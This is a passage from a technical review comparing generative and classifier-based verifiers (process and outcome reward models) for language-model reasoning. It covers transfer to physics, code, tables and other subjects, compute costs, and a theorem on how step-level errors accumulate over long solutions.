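| Physics | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Physics | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
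| Physics | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| Physics | 12 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Code | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Code | 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| Code | 14 | 5 | 0.064 |

The physics result passes the usual 5% threshold only if the verifiers differed on nine questions or fewer, and the code result only if they differed on 17 problems or fewer. Either is possible, because under weighted voting the solver's most frequent answer often wins regardless of the verifier's scores, which limits how often the verifiers differ. Checking whether either result passes requires the results for each question.

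A new experiment with more questions could settle the comparison. If the verifiers differ on a fifth of the questions, an experimenter would need about 240 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 8 points at the 5% threshold, and about 770 for a true lead of 4.5 points.

Even that would account only for chance in which questions are in the test. Retraining the verifiers or sampling new solutions could also change the result. The 8-point lead was measured at the largest number of solutions, where the classifier's score had dropped. Averaging the lead over all sample sizes would give a steadier measure.

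### The teacher's text

ThinkPRM learned from text written by a model more than twice its size, while DiscPRM learned only from "correct" and "incorrect" labels. A smaller model can learn a good deal from a larger model's text, such as when to recompute a result or recheck earlier work. If ThinkPRM is the better verifier in physics, the reason may be that it writes text when verifying or that it learned from a larger model's text, and the comparison can't separate the two.

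The teacher probably didn't pass on any physics, since the chains are about mathematics and there are only 1,000 of them, but it could have passed on a way of checking. The confound therefore matters more for comparing the two kinds of verifier than for deciding between skill and knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that a larger teacher isn't necessary. Khalifa and colleagues also trained QwQ-32B-Preview on chains it had written itself, and its F1 on the two parts of ProcessBench rose from 50.6 to 73.1 and from 55.5 to 73.2. With the best prompt they tried, the same model scored 65.4 and 69.0 without this training, so training added perhaps four to eight points, and only in mathematics. A cleaner design would have the 14-billion-parameter backbone write its own chains, or would give the classifier the teacher's text as well, by training the backbone on the chains before adding the classifier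 head.

### Checking tables by running code

A verifier can also run code as part of its checking. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a generative step verifier that writes an analysis of each step and then a short Python program to test it. The verifier runs the program and reads the output before giving its verdict.

They trained it on mathematics problems with labels based on progress. A model finishes the solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and the label depends on the ratio of the two success rates:

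$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}$$

A step counts as correct if the model's success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. A step that lowers the rate from 60% to 45% has a ratio of 0.75 and counts as wrong, even though nearly half of the continuations still succeed. QwQ-32B, the successor to ThinkPRM's teacher, then wrote the analyses and programs. Consensus filtering removed about half of the data and left Zhao and colleagues with 23,000 examples.

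Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, tried this design on questions about tables, for example which teams in a racing season had at least three drivers. They trained new verifiers by the same recipe instead of transferring the mathematics-trained one. The training data were two sets of questions about Wikipedia tables, WTQ and TabFact. They tested the verifiers on those sets and on two unfamiliar ones, CRT (harder questions about Wikipedia tables) and SciTab (claims about tables from scientific papers). Each verifier chose the solution with the highest average step score out of eight. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

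| | WTQ | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of questions | 4,344 | 2,024 | 728 | 1,224 |
| Majority voting | 64.9 | 88.5 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 66.1 | 90.2 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 68.9 | 92.4 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Prompted model, 7B | 59.1 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 58.0 |
| Prompted model, 32B (QwQ-32B) | 67.9 | 91.5 | 55.5 | 64.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beat majority voting on the familiar sets but lost to it on both unfamiliar ones. It scored 53% to majority voting's 56% on CRT and 60.6% to 62.6% on SciTab, a gap of 23 or 24 questions on each. The larger version came within about three questions of majority voting on CRT and beat it on SciTab.

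QwQ-32B, GenPRM's teacher, also serves here as a verifier, with no training on tables. The 32-billion-parameter GenPRM did slightly better than QwQ-32B on WTQ and TabFact and slightly worse on SciTab, so at this size the training seems to have helped only on the kind of question it covered. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beat a prompted model on all four sets, but its lead was larger on the familiar sets (7.0 and 4.7 points) than on the others (3.2 and 2.6 points).

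Less accurate checking may explain part of this failure. Tang and colleagues labelled 1,916 steps by hand and found that the smaller GenPRM judged about 91% correctly on WTQ and 90% on TabFact. It did worse on the unfamiliar sets, with 78% on CRT and 85% on SciTab, though the drop on SciTab was small. A verifier that accepted every step would be right on 71% of the whole sample.

The rule for combining step scores did at least as much damage. Steps in a table question often don't depend on one another. In one example, a solution compared two opinion polls using figures from the wrong rows, made four faulty steps, and still named the right poll. Averaging the step scores penalises a solution like that and rewards one that lists many correct but irrelevant steps and ends in a miscount. When Tang and colleagues gave the final steps more weight, a 32-billion-parameter verifier with code gained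 4.6 points on CRT and 2.7 on SciTab. Adding those gains to the scores in the table would put it about four points above majority voting on both sets.

Running code raised step accuracy by about ten points on each of WTQ, TabFact and SciTab, and by six on CRT. This kind of checking seems to carry over between subjects, since counting rows works the same way in a scientific table as in a sports table. But code doesn't always help. In 60 steps where the verdicts with and without code disagreed, the version with code was right in 43. Some of its errors were miscounts caused by uncertainty over whether the header counted as a row.

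The study includes no classifier, so it doesn't show which kind of verifier transfers better. It does show that a generative step verifier can lose its advantage when the test data is only slightly different from the training data, since CRT has the same sort of tables and only the questions are harder.

### The same comparison in preference models

The idea that written judgements transfer better is older than ThinkPRM. It comes from work on preference reward models, which predict which of two responses to a request people would prefer. The classifier version gives each response $y$ to a request $x$ a number $r(x, y)$. Training pushes the preferred response $y_a$ above the other one, $y_b$, by minimising

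$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared such a classifier with a generative model that writes its reasoning before choosing. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on solutions in mathematics, code and logic. On held-out examples of the same kind, the classifier scored about 94% and the generative model 90%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a separate test set, the classifier scored below chance and the generative model scored 87.2%.

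Unlike the ThinkPRM comparison, this one includes the untrained backbone's score on the new questions. The same Llama model got 76.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with prompting alone, and training on reasoning added more than ten points. On the rest of RewardBench, which covers chat and safety, its score fell from 78.0% to 75.0% after training. RewardBench's reasoning questions are mathematics and code, so the improvement did not require transfer to a new subject.

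There was no larger teacher either, because the Llama model wrote its own training chains. In a separate experiment on general chat data, Mahan and colleagues varied which model wrote the first round of chains. After that round, the model scored 77.3% on RewardBench with its own chains, 77.1% with chains from the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 69.6% with chains from GPT-4. After two more rounds, in which the model wrote its own chains, the scores were 77.1%, 63.4% and 78.3% respectively. So a stronger teacher doesn't reliably help on unfamiliar questions and can lower scores substantially. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the student learns to imitate reasoning unlike its own and can't sustain it on new material. If the same holds for step verifiers, ThinkPRM's teacher may have been less of an unfair advantage than it seems.

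*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained a generative model without a teacher. The model reads both responses together and outputs only a letter, "A" or "B", so there is no text for a teacher to write. It had the same backbone and 400,000 training examples as the classifier. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly, first on data like the training set and then on two outside sets, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment.

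| Backbone | Model | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | Classifier | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 8B | Classifier, regularised | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3B | Classifier | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3B | Classifier, regularised | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

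At both sizes, the plain classifier does better on familiar data and the generative model does better on unfamiliar data. Written reasoning can't explain this, because the generative model writes none, and under the definition this report uses for step verifiers it would count as a classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier overfits because its loss is so direct a signal, while the generative model generalises better because it has the harder task of reading a prompt and two responses at once. The results with regularisation, a change to the training loss that discourages overfitting, partly support this. With the 8B backbone, regularisation closed more than half of the gap on RewardBench and most of it on HHH-Alignment, but with the 3B backbone it made the results worse.

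If overfitting explains the preference results, it could also explain ThinkPRM's lead. DiscPRM could have overfitted to its 712,000 labels, and it was trained without the regularisation used in the *GRAM* experiments.

An advantage in ranking may also disappear when the model has to give scores. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, compares a classifier with a generative model that writes out its reasoning, both trained from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same preferences. The generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred response, but most of that advantage disappeared when its probabilities served as the reward for training another model. The paper's explanation is that once a model has written out its reasoning, its probability for one verdict is so close to 1 that the score no longer distinguishes a good response from a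 slightly better one. Building the reward from rankings instead raised the trained model's score on AlpacaEval2, a test of chat ability, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

ThinkPRM's score is a probability of this kind, and in best-of-N selection many solutions could have nearly equal scores. A different rule for choosing answers might change how ThinkPRM compares with DiscPRM.

### Tests from 2026

The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is *Bringing Value Models Back*, by Shan, Zhong and colleagues. They built critics, models that read an unfinished solution and predict how likely the solver is to reach the right answer. One kind outputs a number directly, and the other reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10. Both were trained only on mathematics, with solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the mean squared error of their predictions, where lower is better.

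| Test set | Direct critic | Written critic | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Writing out its reasoning helps a critic more on unfamiliar questions, as it seemed to with ThinkPRM, but critics do no worse on science than on unfamiliar mathematics. The direct critic's error is lower on science than on its training distribution, perhaps because the solver nearly always fails on GPQA, which makes its chance of success easy to guess.

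The written critic also had a teacher model, GPT-5. Training on GPT-5's examples cut its error on familiar mathematics from 0.299 to 0.137, and reinforcement learning against the solver's actual results then cut it to 0.051. GPT-5 itself had an error of 0.129 with the same prompt. Shan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone is enough to improve accuracy, so the teacher may matter less here than it does for ThinkPRM. The comparison is also flawed because the written critic's prompt states the solver's size and average success rate, while the direct critic isn't given this information. Without it, the written critic's error on familiar mathematics rose from 0.051 to 0.058, an increase equal to about half of its lead over the direct critic. Shan and colleagues don't report the effect of removing it on science questions. Predicting success is also a different task from finding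 errors.

They trained direct critics ten times at each of several sizes, and the results varied sharply from run to run, much more than those of the written critics. If step classifiers are as unstable, a single training run of DiscPRM is weak evidence about classifiers in general.

Of these experiments, only the one on hand-labelled table steps measures how well a verifier finds errors in solutions outside mathematics. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) measures this directly for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the existing classifier that did badly in the ThinkPRM code test. It uses MR-Ben, a set of solutions in several subjects with the errors marked.

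| Subject | Errors found (%) | Sound solutions accepted (%) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 45.5 | 71.1 | 55.5 |
| Chemistry | 26.8 | 75.1 | 39.5 |
| Physics | 24.4 | 71.8 | 36.4 |
| Medicine | 14.0 | 73.2 | 23.5 |
| Biology | 13.2 | 86.1 | 22.8 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 73.1 | 19.0 |

The classifier accepts sound solutions at least about as often in other subjects as in mathematics, but it misses more mistakes. It does better in physics and chemistry than in medicine and biology, as mathematics-trained classifiers did when Zeng and colleagues used them for voting. A lack of medical and biological knowledge would explain that difference, but it wouldn't explain the last row, where the classifier finds the fewest errors in logic problems, which need hardly any specialist knowledge.

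Retraining the classifier with added examples from formal planning problems raised its F1 in biology from 22.8 to 29.6. The retrained classifier found 18.4% of the errors instead of 13.2%, but accepted only 75.7% of the sound solutions instead of 86.1%, so it may simply have become stricter.

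## A controlled comparison of four verifier designs across fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues built all four verifier designs from the same backbones and drew their training data from the same solutions. In mathematics, both generative designs beat both classifiers. Across 14 subjects, the generative outcome verifier again did best, but the generative step verifier (ThinkPRM's design) did about as well as the classifiers or slightly worse.

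Every verifier in the 14-subject experiment was trained on questions from all 14 subjects, so the experiment doesn't test transfer. It can still help explain ThinkPRM's lead over the classifier in physics and code, where the classifier had no training. If that lead disappears when both verifiers are trained on the subject, the classifier's lack of training may have caused it.

### Two experiments with the same designs

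For the mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the verifiers on PRM800K, using backbones of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They tested how well the verifiers could accept or reject whole solutions from ProcessBench and pick the best of 16 solutions to grade-school and competition problems.

The 14-subject experiment reused VersaPRM's training data, which consists of 84,098 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions. The test set was 2,063 other MMLU-Pro questions, answered by five solvers. The verifiers' training data included solutions from only one of these solvers. The main backbone was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which ThinkPRM also uses. Two 8-billion-parameter backbones gave the same pattern.

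QwQ-32B generated four verification chains for each training solution, and these chains were then filtered by consensus. To score a solution, each generative verifier averaged over 10 chains, or 16 in mathematics.

### How the ranking changed

In mathematics, the step classifier beat the outcome classifier, as Lightman and colleagues had found. With the smaller backbone, the outcome classifier did worse than majority voting. Both generative verifiers beat both classifiers at picking solutions, and the generative outcome verifier did slightly better than the generative step verifier.

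The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with best-of-16 across the 14 subjects. The verifiers use the 14-billion-parameter backbone, and the figures are averages over five training runs. The last column gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the 16 solutions was correct, which is the highest score any verifier could achieve.

| Solver | Majority voting | Outcome classifier | Step classifier | Generative outcome verifier | Generative step verifier | At least one right |
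| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| gemma-2-9b | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative outcome verifier beat the better of the two classifiers by 2.0 to 5.0 points, or 42 to 104 questions. The classifiers were within a point of each other with every solver. The first version of Lee and colleagues' paper included only one run of this experiment, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated it.

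They call the generative step verifier "not competitive", which seems too harsh given these figures. It came last with three solvers, by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and beat both classifiers with the other two solvers. Averaged over all five, it scored 65.5%, against 65.4% for the step classifier and 65.6% for the outcome classifier.

It did worse when there were fewer solutions to choose from. With four solutions per question, it came last with every solver and trailed the step classifier by 1.3 points on average. This may be because it is too strict. A verifier that rejects many sound solutions will often reject all four, which makes its choice close to random. With 16 solutions, it is more likely to accept at least one sound one.

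The largest solver is a harder test because it has five times as many parameters as the verifiers. On its solutions, the classifiers barely improved on majority voting, while the generative outcome verifier improved on it by 4.0 points. A verifier that writes out its checks can apparently help a solver much larger than itself.

### New questions in science, medicine and law

After training the verifiers on MMLU-Pro, Lee and colleagues also tested them on GPQA-Diamond, MedQA and LEXam. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the generative outcome verifier beat the other three designs. On the medical and legal questions, both generative designs clearly beat both classifiers. The generative outcome verifier beat the generative step verifier on solutions from SmolLM3-3B and was about level with it on solutions from gemma-2-9b.

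With SmolLM3-3B's solutions, the generative step verifier came last on MMLU-Pro but beat both classifiers in medicine and law. The verifiers and the solver were the same in both tests, so the change in ranking must come from the new questions. *GRAM*'s preference experiments showed the same pattern. The classifiers here may have learned something specific to MMLU-Pro's questions that didn't help elsewhere.

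This is some evidence that generative verifiers perform better on new kinds of questions, but it doesn't show whether they perform better on new subjects, since MMLU-Pro includes law and health.

The solvers were also a problem in the medical and legal tests. Lee and colleagues kept only two and left out the other three because they did very badly, even compared with random guessing. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters should do better than that on medical questions, so the answer format may have caused the low scores, rather than the medical content. If so, the format could also have affected the two solvers they kept.

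### Training on one subject at a time

Lee and colleagues also trained a separate verifier of each design on each MMLU-Pro subject, tested it on that subject, and compared it with the version trained on all 14. The classifiers did much worse when trained on only one subject, and the outcome classifier's performance fell slightly more than the step classifier's. The generative verifiers did only a little worse, and in some subjects they improved.

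The experiment measures sample efficiency, meaning how well a verifier does with little training data, and Lee and colleagues describe the result in these terms too. Every verifier was tested on subjects it had been trained on, so a verifier trained only on law was tested on law. The amount of training data fell from 84,098 solutions to 7,806 in law and 1,275 in history. The result therefore doesn't show that generative verifiers transfer better to unfamiliar subjects.

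The comparison suggests that classifiers can learn from other subjects, since the law classifier improved a good deal when its training data also included the other 13. The generative verifiers gained little from the extra subjects, perhaps because their backbone, like ThinkPRM's, could already check solutions fairly well and needed only a few examples of the format.

To test transfer, an experimenter would train each design on 13 subjects and test it on the fourteenth, holding out each subject in turn. The untrained backbone, given a prompt, would serve as a baseline.

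### What else differed between the designs

The generative verifiers didn't get equal amounts of training data. Consensus filtering left 171,780 chains for the outcome version and 94,156 for the step version, because the filter is stricter for step verdicts. The table shows the share of chains that remained in each subject after Lee and colleagues had also balanced the numbers of "Yes" and "No" verdicts. The chain counts are estimates based on four chains per training solution.

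| Subject | Kept, outcome version (%) | Kept, step version (%) | Chains, outcome version | Chains, step version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | 37.0 | 13.5 | 8,900 | 3,300 |
| Law | 51.6 | 22.7 | 16,100 | 7,100 |
| Psychology | 28.3 | 22.8 | 8,900 | 7,200 |
| Business | 54.3 | 24.7 | 15,100 | 6,900 |
| History | 28.4 | 26.0 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Philosophy | 48.6 | 26.8 | 6,100 | 3,400 |
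| Health | 40.5 | 27.7 | 11,700 | 8,000 |
| Chemistry | 71.9 | 30.1 | 18,800 | 7,900 |
| Biology | 42.0 | 30.4 | 10,800 | 7,800 |
| Mathematics | 70.3 | 30.8 | 19,500 | 8,600 |
| Other | 42.9 | 31.0 | 13,400 | 9,700 |
| Physics | 77.0 | 34.2 | 20,600 | 9,100 |
| Economics | 50.9 | 37.0 | 15,800 | 11,500 |
| Computer science | 70.1 | 38.9 | 4,600 | 2,500 |

The outcome version had more than twice as many chains in engineering, chemistry, mathematics, law, physics and business, but only slightly more in history.

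The number of chains probably explains little of the difference in accuracy, though. When Lee and colleagues stopped requiring the step version's chains to match the labels step for step, the share that survived the filter rose from 28.0% to 45.5%, or about 153,000 chains. The verifier's best-of-16 score rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, while the outcome version scored 70.0%. In the mathematics experiment, the two versions had almost equal numbers of chains (34,286 for outcomes and 35,666 for steps), and the outcome version was still slightly ahead.

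The step labels are a bigger concern. The outcome labels came from the answer key, but Llama-3.1-70B produced the step labels, which are wrong for perhaps a quarter of the solutions. To see whether better step labels would help, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the steps, but because of a parsing problem it replaced only 60% of the labels. The step classifier gained 1.0 point and the generative step verifier 0.6, which left both well behind the generative outcome verifier. Label errors could still be a cause of the gap, because the new labels also came from a language model.

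In the 14-subject experiment, the outcome labels also match the best-of-N test better, because both depend only on whether the final answer is right. A step verifier learns to reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step, and doing so can lower its best-of-N score. The outcome verifiers didn't have this advantage in mathematics, because Lee and colleagues gave a PRM800K solution a positive outcome label only if people had found no wrong step in it.

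This change in the labels might explain part of the reversal. Between the mathematics experiment and the 14-subject one, the outcome classifier caught up with the step classifier, and the generative outcome verifier extended its lead over the generative step verifier, as one would expect if the labels were responsible. Expert step labels in law or medicine would show whether the generative outcome verifier is better at finding mistakes or only at predicting answers.

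Lee and colleagues trained every verifier with LoRA, which learns a correction to the backbone's weights. The rank of this correction was twice as high for the generative designs. Doubling the rank for either step design changed the best-of-16 score by less than half a point, so it matters little. Retraining all the weights might still change the order of the four designs. It could help the classifiers more, since they have to learn a new kind of output while the generative verifiers still write text, but it could also make the classifiers overfit.

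The comparison also left out reinforcement learning, so its results may understate what generative verifiers can do. Reinforcement learning cut the error of Shan and colleagues' written critic by more than half.

As with ThinkPRM, only the generative designs learned from a larger model's text. But ThinkPRM's chains were all about mathematics, whereas thousands of the chains here were about law and medicine. In one law question, a shopper sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. QwQ-32B's chain includes the rule that Good Samaritan laws protect people who help but don't oblige anyone to help. A verifier trained on 16,000 such chains may have learned some law as well as how to check. The generative designs' advantage in medicine and law could therefore come partly from knowledge that the classifiers never received.

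### Why ThinkPRM's ranking was different

Khalifa and colleagues found that a generative step verifier clearly beat a step classifier outside mathematics, but Lee and colleagues found almost no difference. Both teams used the same backbone, so it can't explain the disagreement. The table lists the differences between the two studies.

| | Khalifa and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
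| Subjects in verification training | Mathematics | All 14 test subjects |
| Source of step labels | People | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Chains for the generative step verifier | 1,000 | 94,156 |
| Solutions for the step classifier | About 98,000 | 84,098 |
| Selection rule | Weighted majority voting | Best-of-N |
| Test questions | 86 in physics, 200 in code | 2,063 in 14 subjects |
| Generative step verifier's lead over the step classifier | 8 points in physics, 4.5 in code | −0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the solver |

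The most likely explanation is that only Lee and colleagues' classifier was trained on labels for the subjects in its test. Such labels make a big difference to step classifiers, as VersaPRM's results in law showed. The generative step verifier could therefore have lost its lead only because the classifier got better.

This can't be the full explanation, because in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment both step verifiers had been trained on the subject and the generative one still performed better. The source of the labels might explain that result, since people labelled the steps only in mathematics. If a label is wrong, consensus filtering discards chains that contain the correct judgement of the step and keeps those that repeat the mistake. However, when Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random, the step classifier's performance fell more than the generative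 step verifier's. But a language model's mistakes aren't random, and consistent mistakes may be easier for a verifier to learn.

The selection rule matters too, as Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. They trained an outcome classifier only on mathematics and tested it on GPQA, choosing among 32 solutions per question. Majority voting scored 63.5%. Using the classifier raised the score to 63.9% with best-of-32 and 65.0% with weighted majority voting, gains of 0.4 and 1.5 points. Weighted voting could reverse a ranking of step verifiers only if it helped generative ones more than classifiers. It might, because generative verifiers tend to give nearly identical scores. Best-of-N has to choose between those scores, whereas weighted voting can count the answers among the solutions that the verifier accepts.

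Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. If the two verifiers in the physics test differed on 17 of the 86 questions, the 95% confidence interval for ThinkPRM's 8-point lead would run from about −1 to 17 points, which includes nearly every difference Lee and colleagues found.

Lee and colleagues could do much to resolve the disagreement without any new training. They already have generative and discriminative step verifiers that they trained on PRM800K's human labels, but they tested them only on mathematics. They could run both on MMLU-Pro's other 13 subjects, under both selection rules. If the generative verifier did much better, the training subject would explain most of the disagreement. If the two performed about equally, ThinkPRM's lead would look more like chance, or like a result of its classifier having had so much more training data.

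A second experiment could test whether the source of the labels contributes to the reversal. It would use Llama-3.1-70B to relabel PRM800K's solutions and retrain both step verifiers on the new labels. If the generative verifier then lost its lead in mathematics, the label source would be at least partly responsible.

### What written checks cost

Generative verifiers are much slower than classifiers. On MMLU-Pro solutions, Lee and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds per solution for each classifier, 0.0571 for the generative outcome verifier (roughly 110 times as long) and 0.0306 for the generative step verifier (roughly 60 times as long). The generative step verifier is faster than the outcome one because it stops at the first error.

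Lee and colleagues compared the designs with equal numbers of solutions, which ignores this cost. Someone who saves on checking can sample more solutions instead. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count both costs in one formula. If a verifier is the same size as the solver, writes $V$ chains for each of $S$ solutions, and uses $\lambda$ times as many tokens per chain as the solver uses per solution, the total cost is

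$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V)$$

measured in solutions. Their trained verifiers had $\lambda = 2$. Choosing among 16 solutions with ten chains each would then cost as much as sampling 16 × 21 = 336 solutions and taking a majority vote.

By this measure, written checks are a poor use of a small compute budget. On competition mathematics, a generative outcome verifier with 8 billion parameters needed eight times as much compute as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. It beat majority voting's best accuracy by 3.8 points, but used 128 times as much compute to do so. Majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so compute beyond that point has to be used for something else. Singhi and colleagues found that as the compute budget $C$ increases, the number of solutions should grow faster (as $C^{0.57}$) than the number of written checks per solution (as $C^{0.39}$). With ten times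 the budget, that means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks for each.

In a test outside mathematics, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no verification training checked its own answers to GPQA-Diamond questions. It scored 2.5 points higher than majority voting, using 256 times the compute. The test had only 64 questions, so the gain amounts to one or two more correct answers.

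Montgomery and colleagues compared generative verifiers with classifiers given equal computing time, using problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Sampling 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds on one graphics processor. Their classifier scored all 32 in 1.66 seconds, while a generative verifier called Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check each of them twice. Heimdall was slower partly because it has 32 billion parameters and the classifier has 1.5 billion. Combining the classifier's scores with voting worked better than Heimdall at every time limit under 22.5 minutes per problem, but Heimdall could overtake it with more time.

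The paper's headline result, a 15.3-point lead for the classifier at 13.8 minutes, is less impressive than it sounds. According to the paper's timings, Heimdall can sample and check only one solution in that time, so it has nothing to choose between, while the classifier can choose among 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall can check four solutions, the classifier leads by 2.8 points.

Neither team compared generative verifiers with classifiers at equal budgets outside mathematics, but Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. For all five solvers, their generative outcome verifier did better choosing among eight solutions per question than either classifier did choosing among 16. But it used ten chains to check each solution. If each chain is twice as long as a solution, a classifier with the same backbone could choose among about 100 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B for the same compute.

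For that solver, 100 solutions probably wouldn't be enough for the outcome classifier to catch up with the generative outcome verifier. The classifier gained 4.4 points when the number of solutions went from two to four, 2.3 points from four to eight, and 0.9 from eight to 16. If its gains keep shrinking like this, it will level off at about 65.6%, below the 67.6% that the generative verifier reached with eight solutions. With SmolLM3-3B, the classifier's gains shrank more slowly, and it might well overtake the generative verifier. So outside mathematics, written checks may sometimes be worth the extra compute, at least for someone with a large compute budget.

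Sampling more solutions and voting doesn't help on video questions either. *Selecting or Solving?*, a 2026 study of verifiers for video reasoning, raised the number of solutions per question from 8 to 16 on one test set. The share of questions with at least one right solution rose from 78.8% to 82.5%, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed at about 59%, so only a verifier could make use of the extra solutions.

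Newer classifiers need even less computation because they read the solver's internal state instead of its text. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds one special token to a solution and trains a small addition to the solver to turn that token into a score. The solver has already processed the solution, so each score takes only one more step of computation. In the paper's mathematics tests, this method did better than existing verifiers, and stopping unpromising solutions early saved up to 90% of the tokens. *HSRM* (2026) uses a separate small model to read the solver's internal state. With a large solver, it matched a 7-billion-parameter step classifier on grade-school mathematics, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute for checking. These verifiers depend on a particular solver's internal state, so a developer who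 changes solvers would probably have to train a new verifier.

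## Why step-by-step verdicts fail on long solutions

Across 14 subjects, the generative outcome verifier clearly beat both classifiers, while the generative step verifier only matched them. Lee and colleagues attribute the step verifier's weaker results to long solutions and errors in the step labels. A longer solution has more steps to misjudge, and one misjudged step is enough to reject a correct solution. If they are right, the weaker results come from how the step verifier learns and combines its verdicts, and are not evidence that written checking fails outside mathematics.

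The claim that step-by-step verdicts fail on long solutions is based on theorems and experiments. The theorems describe scores that the experiments didn't use, but the experiments do show that the generative step verifier helps least in subjects with long solutions.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a step verifier flags each correct step with probability 2% and each wrong step with probability 80%, independently of the other steps, and rejects any solution with a flagged step. It accepts a solution of $T$ correct steps with probability $0.98^T$. If one of the $T$ steps is wrong, it accepts the solution with probability $0.2 \times 0.98^{T-1}$, because it must miss the wrong step and flag none of the others.

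| Steps | Flawless solution accepted | Solution with one error accepted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 4.9 |

At 30 steps, the verifier rejects almost half of the flawless solutions. It also rejects a larger share of flawed solutions as they get longer, so the ratio of the two acceptance rates stays the same. An acceptance is therefore equally good evidence of correctness at every length.

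The false alarms matter most when there are few solutions to choose from. If each solution has 30 steps and eight of 16 solutions are flawless, the verifier has a 99.8% chance of accepting at least one flawless solution. If two of four are flawless, the chance is only 79%. This fits the earlier result that the generative step verifier did worst of the four designs when it had four solutions per question.

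The example probably overstates the problem, because false alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice. A verifier that misreads a question may flag several steps in one solution and none in the next. In the extreme case, all the false alarms fall in the same 2% of solutions, and the verifier accepts 98% of flawless solutions at any length.

### What the theorems prove

Lee and colleagues assume that if the final answer is right, every step is right. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct, given the question, the solution and the correctness of all earlier steps. The probability that the whole solution is correct is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

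$$f(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} u_t, \qquad \log f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log u_t$$

A step classifier estimates each $u_t$ by $\hat u_t$ and, in the theory, multiplies the estimates. Its error on the log scale is the sum of its errors on the steps:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \log \hat u_t - \log u_t$$

Each $\delta_t$ has an average part $m_t$ (the bias) and a random part $\xi_t$ (the noise). The theorem needs three assumptions about the noise:

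- Averaged over the steps, its variance is at least $\sigma^2$.
- Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below $-\rho$. Errors can therefore cancel out only to a limited extent.
- The variance outweighs the cancelling, so $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$.

The proof is short. The expected squared error is at least the variance of the summed noise, because any bias only adds to it. That variance is the sum of the $T$ separate variances plus twice the sum of the covariances. The variances add up to at least $\sigma^2 T$. At most $kT$ pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, so the covariances can take away at most $2k\rho T$. Hence

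$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \;\ge\; (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Sampling the verification chain in a generative step verifier adds noise of at least $\tau^2$ per step, and the bound becomes $(\sigma^2 + \tau^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$.

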